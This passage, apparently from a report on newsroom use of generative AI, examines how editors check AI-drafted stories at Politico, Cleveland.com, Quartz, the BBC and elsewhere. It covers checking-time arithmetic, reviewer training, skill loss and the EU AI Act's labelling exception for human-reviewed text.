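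If the reports have to be instant, the publisher must check them before or after delivery, for example by testing samples. Suppose subscribers order 1,000 reports a month, and editors check 50 at random and find no errors. The true error rate could still be almost 6%, or nearly 60 faulty reports that month. A publisher can learn from sampling that a tool is bad, but sampling doesn't correct errors in the other 950 reports that subscribers receive.

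Random samples also tend to miss rare problems. If one request in 500 asks about an organisation that has no position on the bill in question, a sample of 50 has only about a 10% chance of including one. Editors therefore need to write difficult requests of their own, as Politico's journalists did. They also must repeat the tests when the underlying model changes, because the new version may fail on requests the old one handled well.

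Reports generated on demand are also harder to correct. A correction added to an article reaches everyone who opens it afterwards. With on-demand reports, the publisher has to keep a copy of each one, find the others that contain the same error and write to the people who received them. Some subscribers may object to having their reports kept and searched, since a lobbyist's requests can reveal what a client is planning.

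Another option is to limit the topics. The software could look up every organisation in a request and decline to write about any that Politico's reporting doesn't mention. That would have stopped the report on the basket weavers. But subscribers would lose help with obscure subjects, where a tool that searches a large archive is most useful. The limit would also do little to prevent errors on familiar topics such as abortion law, which any political news site would permit.

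Drawing on Politico's own archive did not keep Report-Builder from making errors. A stricter version of the tool would show only passages copied from articles, each with its date, much as the Stanford court tool copies its quotations from the file. It could not invent a lobbying campaign, and readers would see that a passage about Roe v. Wade came from 2022. However, subscribers would have to combine the passages themselves, and the tool would become more like the search engine that management said it was.

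Politico could also have prepared reports on a few hundred common topics in advance. Editors could have checked these properly and rechecked them when the news changed, though subscribers would not have got the customisation they had asked for. But many subscribers probably need much the same report on a subject such as the progress of a major bill.

In November 2026, Politico announced that it was testing a different arrangement, in which a small group of energy subscribers could reach its journalism from inside Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, according to Editor and Publisher's *POLITICO begins testing MCP linking its energy journalism to AI tools*. If a subscriber asks one of these assistants for a summary, another company's model writes it. Politico's editors can check the articles they supply and test typical requests, but they ordinarily could not approve the summary before the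 subscriber reads it, and may never learn if it was wrong.

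## Cleveland.com's AI rewrite desk and the limits of volume

Politico's tools published text before any editor had approved it. Cleveland.com, the website of The Plain Dealer, Ohio's largest newspaper, also uses a language model to write news, but its editor, Chris Quinn, says a reporter and an editor review every story. The reporter who gathered the facts is normally the last person to read a draft, which makes this arrangement stronger than CNET's, at least in principle. How well it works depends a good deal on how many stories each person has to check.

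### One story through the desk

In October 2025 Quinn advertised for an "AI rewrite specialist", according to CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026). In January he hired Joshua Newman, who uses an in-house version of ChatGPT from the paper's owner, Advance Local. The job was modeled on the old rewrite desk, where journalists took calls from reporters in the field and turned their notes into prose.

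Hannah Drown, who covers Lorain County, used the desk for a 600-word story about 41 county sheriff's cruisers that faced possible repossession. The Washington Post's *An Ohio newspaper has a new star writer. It isn’t human* (2026) describes the usual steps. The reporter types up her notes and quotations and sends them to the specialist. He prompts the model for a full draft, reviews it, and returns it to the reporter for a final review before publication. Drown said she still outlined her stories and decided what the news was.

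Both the reporter and the specialist therefore see the notes, and the reporter gives final approval. Quinn promised readers the same in a letter on 14 February, which *AI Didn't Write This* quotes: "We fact-check everything. Editors review it. Reporters get the final say." Newman and the reporters also check the quotations, which they have found the model gets wrong most often.

Drown and Newman could catch different errors. If Drown wrote in her notes that a lender "might" repossess the cruisers and the draft had "would" instead, Newman could catch the mistake by comparing the two. If her notes were unclear, he might not notice, but Drown could, because she had spoken to the people involved. CNET's editors had nobody with that first-hand knowledge to ask.

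The reporter's final review is a weaker check when she has only forwarded a press release or a meeting transcript, which the desk also accepts. Unless she makes some calls, she knows no more about the subject than the specialist does, and her review is just a second reading of the same document.

### The extra workday

Quinn mainly argues that the desk frees the equivalent of an extra workday a week for each reporter, which reporters spend on interviews and meetings. His newsroom has shrunk from about 400 people in the late 1990s to 71, and the desk mostly covers outlying counties where the paper closed its bureaus years ago. Leila Atassi, the editor who oversees Newman, told CJR that Drown had used the time to sit at kitchen tables with farmers who feared losing their land to industry. This is a real benefit if it holds up, since a model can't do that reporting.

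Atassi also said that reporters were producing the same number of stories per week as before. Quinn told the Post that reporters covering the counties were now expected to file four stories a day with AI's help. Both statements can be true only if these reporters already filed about that many, or if Atassi meant the whole newsroom. An earlier set of AI tools had found so many stories that reporters spent more time typing than ever, so the newsroom has already seen some saved time lead to more output.

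A reporter who files four stories a day files 20 in a five-day week, so saving one eight-hour day would mean saving 24 minutes per story. That is plausible for a short article, but a reporter who skimmed the drafts would appear to save even more, so the extra workday isn't evidence of careful review. Quinn also cites more than 10 million page views in a year for stories that a separate tool made from the paper's podcasts, but page views don't measure accuracy.

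Atassi acknowledged that the model makes errors but said none had reached publication. The desk had been running for about six weeks when CJR published her comments on 25 February, and she could count only the errors that someone had noticed.

Four current and former journalists told the Post anonymously that the growing reliance on AI had harmed quality and morale. One said the AI stories had minimal guardrails, despite claims of thorough editing and fact-checking. Quinn disputed this and repeated that a reporter and an editor review every draft. An outsider can't tell who is right without a record of what the reviewers compared and changed. Another journalist feared that the tools would deprive younger colleagues of training, and a third's performance review had faulted them for using AI too little.

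Outside critics mostly defended writing as part of a reporter's job. Many journalists felt the arrangement would make them "mere stenographers", according to the American Press Institute's *We need to learn to talk about AI*. Aimee Rinehart, an AI product manager at the Associated Press, took the other side, telling colleagues that reporting and writing were separate skills and that many editors would prefer an AI-written article (Tani, 2026, *It’s bots vs. reporters at the AP*). The AP said the discussion didn't reflect its overall position.

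Rinehart's distinction is partly fair, since plenty of good reporters write badly. But reporters also notice what is missing as they write. Someone drafting the cruisers story would need a sentence on what the lender says, and might realise that she had never called the lender. A model can produce a draft that reads smoothly without that sentence, and the reporter then has to notice the gap in finished text.

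Nick Diakopoulos, one of the researchers who tested document tools on the TikTok case, worried that readers in Cleveland would learn what had happened but not why it mattered. Quinn replied that this was why a person directs the model and people still write most of the in-depth stories. He said part of the experiment was to find out when a story becomes too complex for the desk to handle efficiently. Poynter reported in April 2026 that the site had also introduced AI-generated videos, with a talking building as a mascot.

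### A byline without a reporter

In September 2026 Cleveland.com published a story saying that the law director of Cuyahoga County was stepping down. The byline named Kaitlin Durbin, a government reporter who was on her honeymoon. *Journalist Accuses Ohio's Main Newspaper of Slapping Her Name on an AI* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she wrote on X on 7 September that she "did not write or review a word of it" and that the story drew nothing from her past reporting. She also asked whether the site thought it owned her name.

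Cleveland.com removed the reporter's name and added a note saying "a reporter's byline was added to the story in error". Tobitt recorded that the byline became "Cleveland.com Express Desk", whose biography says that staff review and edit its AI-assisted content. Neither Durbin's post nor the correction alleged a factual error in the story.

The note gave no cause for the mistake. Perhaps someone added Durbin's name because county government is her beat. Another reporter may have supplied the material and approved the draft, in which case only the name was wrong. But Durbin, whom readers would have held responsible, had no say in the story, let alone the final say, and nobody noticed the mistake until the story was online. The publishing system could prevent a repeat by adding a reporter's name only after that reporter has approved the version to be published.

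A byline ordinarily tells readers who did the work and who will answer for it. When a model writes the text, the person who answers for it didn't write it. Under the rule CJR described in February, an AI-drafted story at Cleveland.com carries only the reporter's name, unless the reporter did very little, in which case the reporter and the desk share the byline. Quinn compared the model to Microsoft Excel, which newspapers don't credit either. Crediting only the reporter is defensible for a story like Drown's, because she gathered the facts, approved the wording and can answer questions about both, but a reader may still assume she wrote the sentences.

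The Wall Street Journal took a similar view in August 2026, when it defended a column that the investor Stanley Druckenmiller had written with AI. "My name is on the piece. It's my message," he said. By that standard, a byline is the author's promise to stand behind the content, even if they didn't type it, and Durbin's byline doesn't meet even this looser standard.

In October 2026, unionised journalists at two other Ohio papers, the Akron Beacon Journal and the Record-Courier, asked to have their bylines removed from stories that featured their owner's new AI chatbot (Editor and Publisher, *Journalists in Ohio withhold bylines for 14 days over journalistic integrity concerns*). The journalists had presumably written those stories themselves, but didn't want to vouch for a tool they didn't control.

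A desk byline avoids crediting the wrong person, but it doesn't tell readers whom to hold responsible. The German tabloid Express handles this better. It publishes AI-assisted articles under an invented name, Klara Indernach, whose initials match the German abbreviation for AI, and names the responsible editor in a note below each article.

### Three other arrangements

In December 2025, Business Insider began a month-long pilot of stories published under the byline "Business Insider AI News Desk". TheWrap's *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI* says the stories include obituaries of chief executives, political briefs and the latest Powerball jackpot, and that human editors oversee them. Editor-in-chief Jamie Heller said the desk was for quick stories where more reporting wouldn't "add a ton of value". The company had laid off a fifth of its staff that May, and an employee at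 a union rally said people felt very threatened. Heller responded to such fears by saying that AI doesn't hold "a candle to reporters".

Her criterion is how much reporting a story needs, which differs from how much harm an error would do. A wrong jackpot figure would annoy some lottery players. An obituary may need no interviews, but a false cause of death in it would hurt a family, so the two stories shouldn't get the same check merely because both are quick.

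The Daily Beast tried the technique on a smaller scale, using AI to write "cheats", its 150-word summaries of news stories. An error got through despite the trial's guardrails, according to Arana (2026) in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*. One error is little evidence of how often the guardrails failed, but it shows that they could miss a mistake even in a text that takes under a minute to read.

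Quartz, a business site, publishes at a very different volume. In *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, written for Press Gazette, Waugh (2026) found that the site published at least 52 articles under the name Cris Tolomia on 8 October 2026. They covered dog breeds for children, energy, stock market moves, cybersecurity and AI drug research. Most of the site's AI-assisted content was rewritten from other sources. Waugh put Tolomia's output at around 20,000 words a day. Tolomia had thousands of articles on the site but no biography, photograph or email address. An AI detector judged one Quartz feature to be entirely machine-written. That is weak evidence about the other articles, but the volume is hard to explain without AI.

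The software company Redbrick bought Quartz in 2025 and planned to tie it to a business that makes money from newsletters. Waugh thought that the newsletters still offered original journalism but that the website was being filled cheaply. In *Quartz after the obituary*, Hobson (2026) describes looking at the homepage ten days after the count and finding few clues to which articles AI had produced.

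### 9.6 minutes per story

If one person produces 50 stories in an eight-hour day without a break, each gets

480 minutes / 50 = 9.6 minutes.

That time has to cover choosing the subject, reading the source, prompting the model, checking the draft, writing a headline and publishing. With 52 stories, it falls to 9.2 minutes each.

Nobody appears to have published timings of editors checking short AI-written news stories, so the comparison has to rely on other work. Tolomia's articles averaged about 385 words, if Waugh's estimate is right. Assuming one checkable statement per 20 words, each article had about 20. Members of the public in Irons and colleagues' experiment took 33 to 46 seconds to check each statement, and at that rate checking all 20 would take 11 to 15 minutes.

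By this estimate, checking alone would take longer than the 9.6 minutes available per story, and checking fifty stories would take nine to 13 hours. If the other tasks took five minutes per story, the remaining 4.6 minutes would allow about 14 seconds per statement, which is enough to read a sentence but seldom enough to find its source and compare the two. At the three minutes per figure that Lijo assumed in his cost model, checking three figures would take nine of the 9.6 minutes.

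This is all inference about Quartz. Tolomia may have worked more than eight hours, prepared some articles earlier, or had colleagues who checked them. An experienced business editor may also be much faster than a member of the public reading about science. But to check 20 statements in 4.6 minutes, she would have to work at more than twice the experiment's faster speed, and do so 50 times a day on subjects from dogs to drug research.

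Cleveland.com fares much better by the same arithmetic. A reporter who files four stories a day has 120 minutes for each, and a 600-word draft with 30 checkable statements would take 17 to 23 minutes to check. The rewrite specialist is more likely to be the bottleneck. If three county reporters each sent him four stories a day, he would have 40 minutes per story, still enough to prompt the model and compare the draft with the notes, but with ten such reporters he would have 12 minutes per story.

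### Whether review can keep up

Oxford researcher Felix Simon argues that human review conflicts with the main reason for using AI. "The whole point of AI lies in minimising human touch points," he writes in *Neither humans-in-the-loop nor transparency labels will save the news media*. The Reuters Institute published the essay on its site but says it represents his own view. A model can produce ten times as many articles at little extra cost, but they need roughly ten times as much checking. Simon also expects tired or rushed journalists to approve the output because that is easier. He still calls human review "necessary and laudable" and grants that some uses need less of it than others.

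The timings above roughly quantify his argument. A person who spent eight hours only checking 400-word articles could get through about 31 to 43. A faster model wouldn't raise that limit, because the person's reading and comparing take up all the time. Tools that show the source passage beside each claim might raise it somewhat.

The limit applies to each checker, however, and a publisher can hire more than one. About two people could check fifty articles a day, so human review is possible at Quartz's volume. The articles may not earn enough to pay for it, in which case a publisher has to publish fewer articles, accept more errors or spend more than it would like. Simon is right that review removes much of the saving, but a newsroom that wants the time for reporting, as Quinn says he does, can give up some of it.

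Claims about productivity are hard to judge without knowing which of these choices a publisher has made. Christian Broughton, chief executive of The Independent, said editors who make full use of its AI tools are "six times more economically productive", according to Press Gazette's *AI in the newsroom at Reuters, Reach, Independent and Metropolis*. He also said the tools are always subject to human oversight. If he meant six times as many articles, an editor who used to have 90 minutes per article would have 15. He may have meant revenue, in which case we can't infer anything about checking time from the figure.

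Some publishers are also automating the check. *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026) describes outlets in the United States, Canada, Croatia and Italy that use AI systems to research, write and fact-check. This removes the limit on volume, but the AI models used as checkers in Fox and colleagues' tests did little better than chance at finding omissions.

#### Routine stories and structured sources

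Publishers could reply that the stories they automate are simple enough to need less checking. Quinn uses the desk mostly for brief, straightforward stories. Gina Chua, who studies AI and journalism at the City University of New York, told CJR that AI can plausibly write simple stories, though it is better if a human looks at them before publication.

The reply is convincing for some stories. A lottery report might contain eight facts, all of them on one official page. Checking them at 33 seconds each would take under four and a half minutes, so an editor could check 50 such reports in less than four hours. The editor would still check every fact, but wouldn't have to hunt for the source or interpret it.

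The television station News 5 Cleveland is another favourable case. Under the policy it announced in *News 5 makes change to AI policy*, its journalists may use AI to turn their own broadcast scripts into web articles, which reporters and digital staff then review. The scripts are short, and the station has already had reason to check them for broadcast. The main risk is that the AI changes something in the conversion, which the journalist who wrote the script is well placed to notice.

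A story on a simple subject may still lack a structured source. CNET's explainer on compound interest was routine financial journalism, yet several errors survived review. Most of Quartz's AI-assisted content rewrote other sources. If the source was a news article, an editor could compare the draft with it to check whether the model had copied a claim correctly, but the original might still be wrong. Errors are also rarer in routine stories, which may make reviewers less likely to spot them.

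A draft can match an official document exactly and still need more reporting. The British publisher Reach gave its drafting tool a 35-page planning document about replacing a mill with industrial units. The tool wrote ten paragraphs and led with a detail from page 33, that the developers would also demolish the café at the entrance. This was good news judgement, and an editor could confirm the detail in a minute by opening that page. Reach published the story on Facebook, where, by its content chief's account, the woman who runs the café apparently learned of the plan. Checking the draft against the document would not have told an editor that she didn't know, so someone needed to call her before the story ran.

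## How the BBC and other newsrooms organise and train reviewers

On 27 June 2025 the BBC announced public trials of two AI tools that rework stories journalists have already written. A reviewer can therefore compare each draft with a complete story, whereas Cleveland.com's rewrite specialist often has only a reporter's notes. NewscastStudio's *BBC begins public trials of two generative AI news-workflow tools* (2025) describes the arrangements:

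| | At a glance | Style Assist |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A longer BBC news story | A report from the Local Democracy Reporting Service, which the BBC funds and local news organisations provide |
| Model's task | Summarise the story in bullet points, using one approved prompt | Rewrite the report in BBC house style |
| Reviewer's task | A journalist reviews and edits every summary | A senior journalist checks accuracy and clarity |
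| Approval | Before publication | Before publication |
| Aim of the trial | Learn whether summaries help readers | Learn whether the BBC can publish more of these reports without spending more time on them |

The BBC also promised to tell audiences about the AI assistance. Its label, a hexagon with the words "How we used AI", now appears at the top of AI-assisted content, according to Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi (2026), in *AI is reshaping newsrooms, but not in the same way*.

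The single approved prompt is a sensible precaution because the BBC can test it on old stories and fix problems for every journalist at once. For example, if the summaries tend to drop "allegedly", the BBC can correct the prompt. If every journalist wrote their own, the BBC could learn little about the next summary from a mistake in one.

Style Assist's reviewer has a harder job than Cleveland.com's, because at Cleveland.com the reporter who was at the meeting normally reads the draft last. Under the BBC's announced procedure, the last reader is a senior journalist who wasn't there. That journalist can compare the draft with the original report and catch a mistake such as saying councillors approved a plan when the report says they "noted" it. But if the report was unclear about which of two schools would close, and the model picked one, the journalist would have to ring the reporter to check.

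A model can leave out important facts even when it is given a good source. Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, had models adapt 12 news articles for five kinds of reader, including specialists and language learners. A researcher had first listed two to four essential pieces of information in each article, and a journalist had checked the list. The adapted versions kept the main idea but only about 75% of the essential information. Telling the models to preserve the meaning raised that share by only about five percentage points.

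If an article has three essential facts and each independently has a 75% chance of being kept, only about 42% of the versions (0.75³) will contain all three. The BBC's model may do better, since it has one house style to learn. Still, omissions at this rate are another reason for a reviewer to list the essential facts before reading the draft.

Nathalie Malinarich, the BBC's director of growth, innovation and AI, has called the local democracy pilot "very successful", according to ResponseSource, a media services company. She said the BBC was about to build the tool into its content system and use it more widely, for a service with 150 reporters. "Very successful" could mean that stories appeared faster, more of them appeared, or reviewers found few mistakes. No count of the errors in Style Assist's drafts appears to be public. A BBC study published in October 2025 found that AI assistants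 misrepresented the news 45% of the time, but it tested them on answering questions, which is a different task from rewriting one report.

### From 30 minutes to under five

Jalalian Ebrahimi (2026), in *Balancing Automation and Accuracy*, credits the BBC's tools with "reducing manual rewriting from 30 min to under five minutes". He drew on public documents, trial evaluations and industry reports. In July 2026 he and Erik Bucy wrote more cautiously that rewriting a story can take about 30 minutes and that Style Assist "is designed to cut that time down substantially". This later wording describes an aim, so it isn't a sound basis for planning a newsroom's staffing.

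The first version mentions compulsory human review separately from the rewriting time, so the five minutes probably don't include review, though the wording is ambiguous. That version doesn't mention how long later corrections take.

If the report and the draft each have 400 words, a reviewer reading at a typical 240 words a minute needs three minutes and 20 seconds to read both. If the five minutes cover the review, that leaves less than two minutes to compare facts and fix the draft.

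If they don't, the 11 to 15 minutes estimated above for checking a short article could raise the total to between 16 and 20 minutes and cut the saving from 25 minutes to between 10 and 14. A senior journalist comparing two similar texts may well be faster. If BBC editors also reviewed the reports that colleagues rewrote by hand, some review time should be counted for both methods.

Corrections could use up the rest of the time saved. If a missed error takes ten hours to correct, as in Lijo's example, one extra missed error in every 60 stories cancels a saving of ten minutes per story. Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi call the time staff spend verifying AI output a "verification tax". The BBC also wants to publish more local democracy reports, so some of the time it saves will go into reviewing them.

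The news agency Reuters works under much tighter time limits. It can publish some financial alerts in six to eight seconds with AI tools, and requires its journalists to verify AI-generated claims first. In that time, an editor might check one profit figure against the relevant line of a press release, but couldn't read the whole release. Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi think Reuters is well placed to manage the risk because traders quickly notice wrong information. This helps Reuters correct an alert, but some traders may already have acted on it.

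### What different forms of governance can prevent

For the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* (2026), Ramaa Sharma spoke to 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics in 13 countries. She describes newsrooms where staff use AI without any formal process, newsrooms with written guidelines and committees, and larger organisations with dedicated staff for responsible AI. A few newsrooms are also starting to build rules into their software.

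A newsroom with no formal process relies entirely on each journalist's care. Sharma names no example, but she cites a survey of 448 newsrooms in which 57% had no AI representation. The most common measure of success, used by 42%, was time saved, and a reviewer who skims would score well on it.

The Guardian's guidance of March 2026 allows generative AI for limited tasks, such as transcribing audio, analysing parliamentary documents and suggesting image descriptions, with human oversight and a senior editor's explicit permission. These rules can prevent a risky use of AI, but they can't detect a wrong word in a transcript that an editor has allowed it to make.

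Such rules also depend on the managers who grant permission. During a strike by nearly 500 Guardian journalists in December 2024, their union accused management of using ChatGPT and Claude for headlines and image descriptions. At the time, the paper's policy barred AI-generated text intended for publication except in special circumstances. The Guardian disputes details of the accusation.

Written promises of review can be vague about who does it. News 5 Cleveland says its reporters and digital staff review its AI-converted scripts. Its parent company, Scripps, says editors and news managers review all such material. Perhaps all of them do, but unless each knows what the others have checked, a reporter may leave the figures to an editor who assumes the reporter has checked them.

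A central team can find problems that no individual reviewer would see. The BBC's central team, under James Fletcher, covers governance and risk, principles and policy, and evaluation. Fletcher told Sharma that you can't tell from one translation whether a model uses male pronouns too often, but you can from 10,000. Editors still do the daily checking. Annika Ruoranen, who led responsible AI at the Finnish broadcaster YLE, said she had to ask middle managers to take on AI governance when they were already "super packed".

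Scroll, an Indian news site, comes closest to building the rules into the system. Its head of AI product, Sannuta Raghu, has developed the "News Atom", which labels each sentence with where its information came from and who said it. In principle, software could use those labels to warn a reviewer that a rewritten sentence has lost an attribution such as "police say".

The British publisher Newsquest uses a simpler design. Press Gazette reported that Newsquest had 36 AI-assisted reporters, up from seven at the end of 2023. They put a press release into one box in the publishing system and get a draft in another. They then have to check the facts and quotes, with the press release already at hand.

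Shared systems also spread mistakes, because a fault in a common tool reaches every desk at once, just as an improvement does. *How dmg media is building an AI 'foundational layer' for the newsroom* (Henriksson, 2026) describes how the Daily Mail's publisher is turning experiments by a team of four into a common set of tools for copy-editing, metadata and social media.

Software can block publication of a story until someone clicks "approve", but it can't ensure that the person has compared the draft with its source. Veronika Macurova Krizova, a lawyer who became Czech Television's first responsible AI officer in January 2026, told Sharma it was "very easy not to open the citation snippets".

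### Sixteen interviews and the moral crumple zone

Yu and colleagues also interviewed 16 media professionals, ten in Germany, four in China and two in Malaysia, for 60 to 90 minutes each. They chose people from a wide range of jobs and organisations, partly through their own contacts. Two researchers coded the transcripts, and one used Claude Opus 5.5 to merge overlapping codes. The interviews were mainly about personalised news, and most answers about blame concerned hypothetical cases, so the study can show how responsibility goes wrong but not how often this happens.

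Six participants said a human author or editor should be responsible for AI errors. But a journalist at a state-affiliated organisation in China said, "With my pay and resources I can only verify so far," and could show only that every sentence had a source. Onweller and colleagues found that AI-written reports can cite real sources that don't support the sentences citing them.

An editor and manager at a German public broadcaster held management responsible for mistakes in AI text, because no organisation could "put 15,000 people in place" to check it. She made an exception for employees who were negligent or ignored the approval procedure. Yet she sometimes used her own AI assistant at work because the official one didn't meet all her needs. Under that exception, an employee who made a mistake this way would be blamed, even though the organisation's inadequate tool was part of the cause.

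Another German journalist described a colleague who had to leave her post over an AI-generated image in a news report. The journalist felt sorry for the colleague, who had been busy and stressed, but thought the outcome was right because "we own our stories".

Yu and colleagues compare this pattern with the "moral crumple zone", a term from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to a failure takes the blame, which protects the system and those who set it up. An editor is in this position if she must approve 50 drafts in a shift and cannot change the tool or refuse a draft. If one of those drafts contains a false accusation, the publisher can blame her because her name is on the approval.

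Drawing on a review of 209 sources, Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026) describe editorial authority in *FAccT-Checked* as a combination of the right to decide, recognised knowledge and responsibility. They argue that newsrooms gradually defer to models' judgement without adopting a policy to do so. Responsibility can then stay with a journalist who no longer makes most of the decisions.

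The term "crumple zone" fits when the reviewer who takes the blame lacked the time, the sources or the power to stop a story. It fits Benj Edwards at Ars Technica less well. He was ill, but he chose his own tools and had Shambaugh's text in front of him, so much of the responsibility was fairly his.

Holding people responsible can also improve their work. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that students in a simulated flight task showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance than those who weren't. But accountability only helps if the reviewer has a way to find the error. The Chinese journalist, for example, already felt responsible but needed more time.

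### What to teach a reviewer, and what researchers have tested

Most advice on training reviewers is untested. Broadcasting Alliance's *Using AI to Write Better Local News Copy* recommends a few hours of guided practice, a few weeks of close editorial supervision and regular discussions about what is working. It warns that people who use AI in their private lives may not know how to use it for journalism.

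A practical course could begin with failures from published cases, such as a paraphrase in quotation marks, an accusation without its source, a correct number with a false label, and a missing reply from the accused. Trainees would then check drafts with planted errors against the sources, and afterwards see which errors they had missed. This feedback is important because in ordinary work reviewers seldom learn what they missed. Some drafts should contain no errors, or trainees will learn to change something in every text.

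Experiments outside journalism support having reviewers practise on real failures. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had engineering students run a simulated plant with a diagnostic aid. Students who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been told that it could fail. Some participants still followed a wrong diagnosis.

One training session may not be enough. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that people searching images for rare targets kept up their performance better when they had short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback. This suggests that a news desk might do better to give reviewers ten faulty drafts every few weeks than a single training day a year. Whether this works for editors reading text, and what interval is best, is unknown.

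Reviewers also need authority to reject a draft. Reviewers who may only edit will tend to polish drafts that should be sent back. One of the Chinese journalists in Yu and colleagues' study, tired of repeatedly explaining the context to a model, decided to "just go ahead and write it myself". A reviewer should be able to do the same, or hold the story, without first having to argue about the deadline. This is a recommendation, and no experiment appears to have compared news desks with and without this authority.

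### Whether reviewers lose the skill

A reviewer learns what a good story needs partly by writing stories. A junior reporter who rewrites 100 press releases learns what press releases leave out. If a model does the rewriting instead, the reporter may later become a senior editor who has to find the same omissions in the model's drafts without having had that practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". Automation leaves people to monitor the machine and step in when it fails, but takes away the routine work that maintained the skills they need to do so.

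Some of the best evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. When working without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced it and in 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain some of the fall.

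The newsroom evidence is weaker. Ibrahim Shehu, editor-in-chief of Nigeria's Media Trust Group, told the Reuters Institute that many young people in his newsroom were "not thinking a lot" because they wanted the tool to do things quickly. He did not compare them with earlier recruits, and editors have long complained about young reporters. Sharma also cites three studies by Shaw and Nave, with 1,372 participants, in which people adopted wrong AI answers and became more confident. These studies show that people relied too much on AI while using it, but they don't show that people lost skill afterwards.

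AI may also help people learn to write. In experiments by Lira and colleagues (2025), people who practised writing cover letters with an AI tool later wrote better letters without it than people who had practised alone. Seeing good examples seems to have helped. A junior reporter who studies how a model has restructured a council report might benefit too. But a cover letter is a short, standard form, and writing a better one doesn't show that a person can find a false statement.

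Junior journalists could also use the time they save on routine writing to do interviews, which arguably teach them more than press releases do. But editors may instead give them more drafts to review. Nobody seems to have followed junior journalists long enough to say which effect is larger. In a separate Reuters Institute survey, 57% of UK journalists were extremely concerned about AI's potential effect on the value of accuracy, and concern was considerably lower among those who used AI for journalism every day. This may be because daily users have learned what the tools do well, or because they have stopped noticing the tools' faults.

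Given this uncertainty, a newsroom could have juniors write and fact-check some stories each week without AI. It would lose a few hours of output, but that seems worthwhile to keep people who can work without the tool.

### Checking time, spot checks and error logs

Scroll limits how much AI-assisted output its staff review. Raghu told Sharma that staff now go over AI text with a "fine-tooth comb", even text they would otherwise happily publish, and that this causes fatigue. A newsroom could base such a limit on the timings above, at which an editor could check about 16 to 21 short articles in four hours. The editor would also need to be kept off breaking news during those hours, because interruptions would reduce the time for checking.

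Independent spot checks can show whether the review works. The second checker should have the model's original draft and its sources, but not the first reviewer's changes. Suppose the second checker finds 14 errors in a set of drafts, and the first reviewer had corrected eight of them. The estimated catch rate is

8 / 14 ≈ 57%.

With so few errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 33% to 79%. The estimate is also probably too high, because both people will tend to find the easy errors and miss the hard ones. It still shows more than CNET's audit could, and unlike a test with planted errors, it uses mistakes the tool actually made.

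A few newsrooms already test their AI tools regularly. Factchequeado, which serves Spanish speakers in the United States, evaluates its chatbot for migrants every fortnight and has negotiated regular automated tests with the company that built it. Both check the chatbot's answers rather than the share of errors a human reviewer catches, but they could reveal a change in the tool that an editor should know about.

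A few minutes spent comparing a reviewed text with its source can reveal errors. Media Helping Media used Claude to extract the main points of Sharma's findings for its guide *How newsrooms are applying AI rules*, then reworked them. The site says it subjects all its AI output to rigorous human fact-checking. However, the guide states that both Factchequeado and the Argentine organisation Chequeado built chatbots for migrant communities, while Sharma's article describes only Factchequeado's. The guide also describes Scroll's limit as daily, though her article gives no period. Either the model or a person could have introduced these details.

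An error log should include mistakes that reviewers removed before publication, not just those that readers reported. For each mistake, it could record the wrong words, the source that showed they were wrong, and whether the error came from the source, the model or a later edit. Jalalian Ebrahimi recommends standard frameworks for reporting errors, but their benefit for AI-assisted news is untested. The likely benefit is that an editor who sees 12 dropped attributions in a month can change the prompt instead of telling everyone to be more careful.

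A regular review of published corrections adds errors that were noticed only after publication. It will miss any that staff fixed silently, as Politico did with its live summaries. If managers use the log mainly to find someone to punish, reviewers will also have good reason to leave errors out. The log should therefore record how long the reviewer had and whether the sources were available, so that the people who set the workload are held accountable too.

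## The European Union's test for genuine editorial review

Politico's contract required "human oversight" of AI, but the arbitrator did not have to decide how much was enough. Publishers in the European Union now face a similar legal question. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, has required them to label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. They can omit the label if the text has undergone human review or editorial control, and if a person or company holds editorial responsibility, meaning ultimate legal responsibility for publishing it.

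The article doesn't explain what a reviewer has to do, so publishers have to consult the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, issued on 20 July 2026.

### Which texts need a label

The duty falls on the organisation that uses the AI system, which for a news story is normally the publisher, not the individual journalist. The European Commission reads "matters of public interest" broadly, to include politics, public services, the courts, health, consumer safety, and economic or cultural developments that people may want to debate. One of its examples is a newspaper website's AI summary of an article about a town council's decision. Advertisements and fantasy novels are mostly outside the rule.

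The rule covers only published text, meaning text that a fairly large and open-ended group of unrelated people can read, whether or not they pay. A news summary that a chatbot shows only to the user who asked for it doesn't count as published. In the EU, Politico would have had to label its Live Summaries, because everyone could see them on the homepage and no one reviewed them first. It probably wouldn't have had to label Report-Builder's reports under this rule, because each went to a single subscriber. Article 50(1) separately requires chatbot makers to ensure that users know they are dealing with AI.

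Publishers outside the EU must also comply if they foresee that people in the EU will read their AI text. The rule clearly covers an American site with a European edition. It is less clear whether it covers a local Ohio paper that is available in Europe but has few readers there.

A publisher can also label everything and review nothing. Adding a label takes almost no effort, while checking a text takes an editor's time. The law firm Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) points out that readers can't learn from the label whether the text is true or who takes responsibility for it. So Article 50(4) only prohibits publishers from leaving the label off AI text that nobody has checked, and doesn't require anyone to check it.

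### What the reviewer has to do

The Commission explains the exception in points 133 to 138 of its guidelines. It describes human review as a "deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement of the subject. The review must at least include fact-checking. Editorial control means that a responsible editor actually uses the power to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, such as false information or an untrustworthy source.

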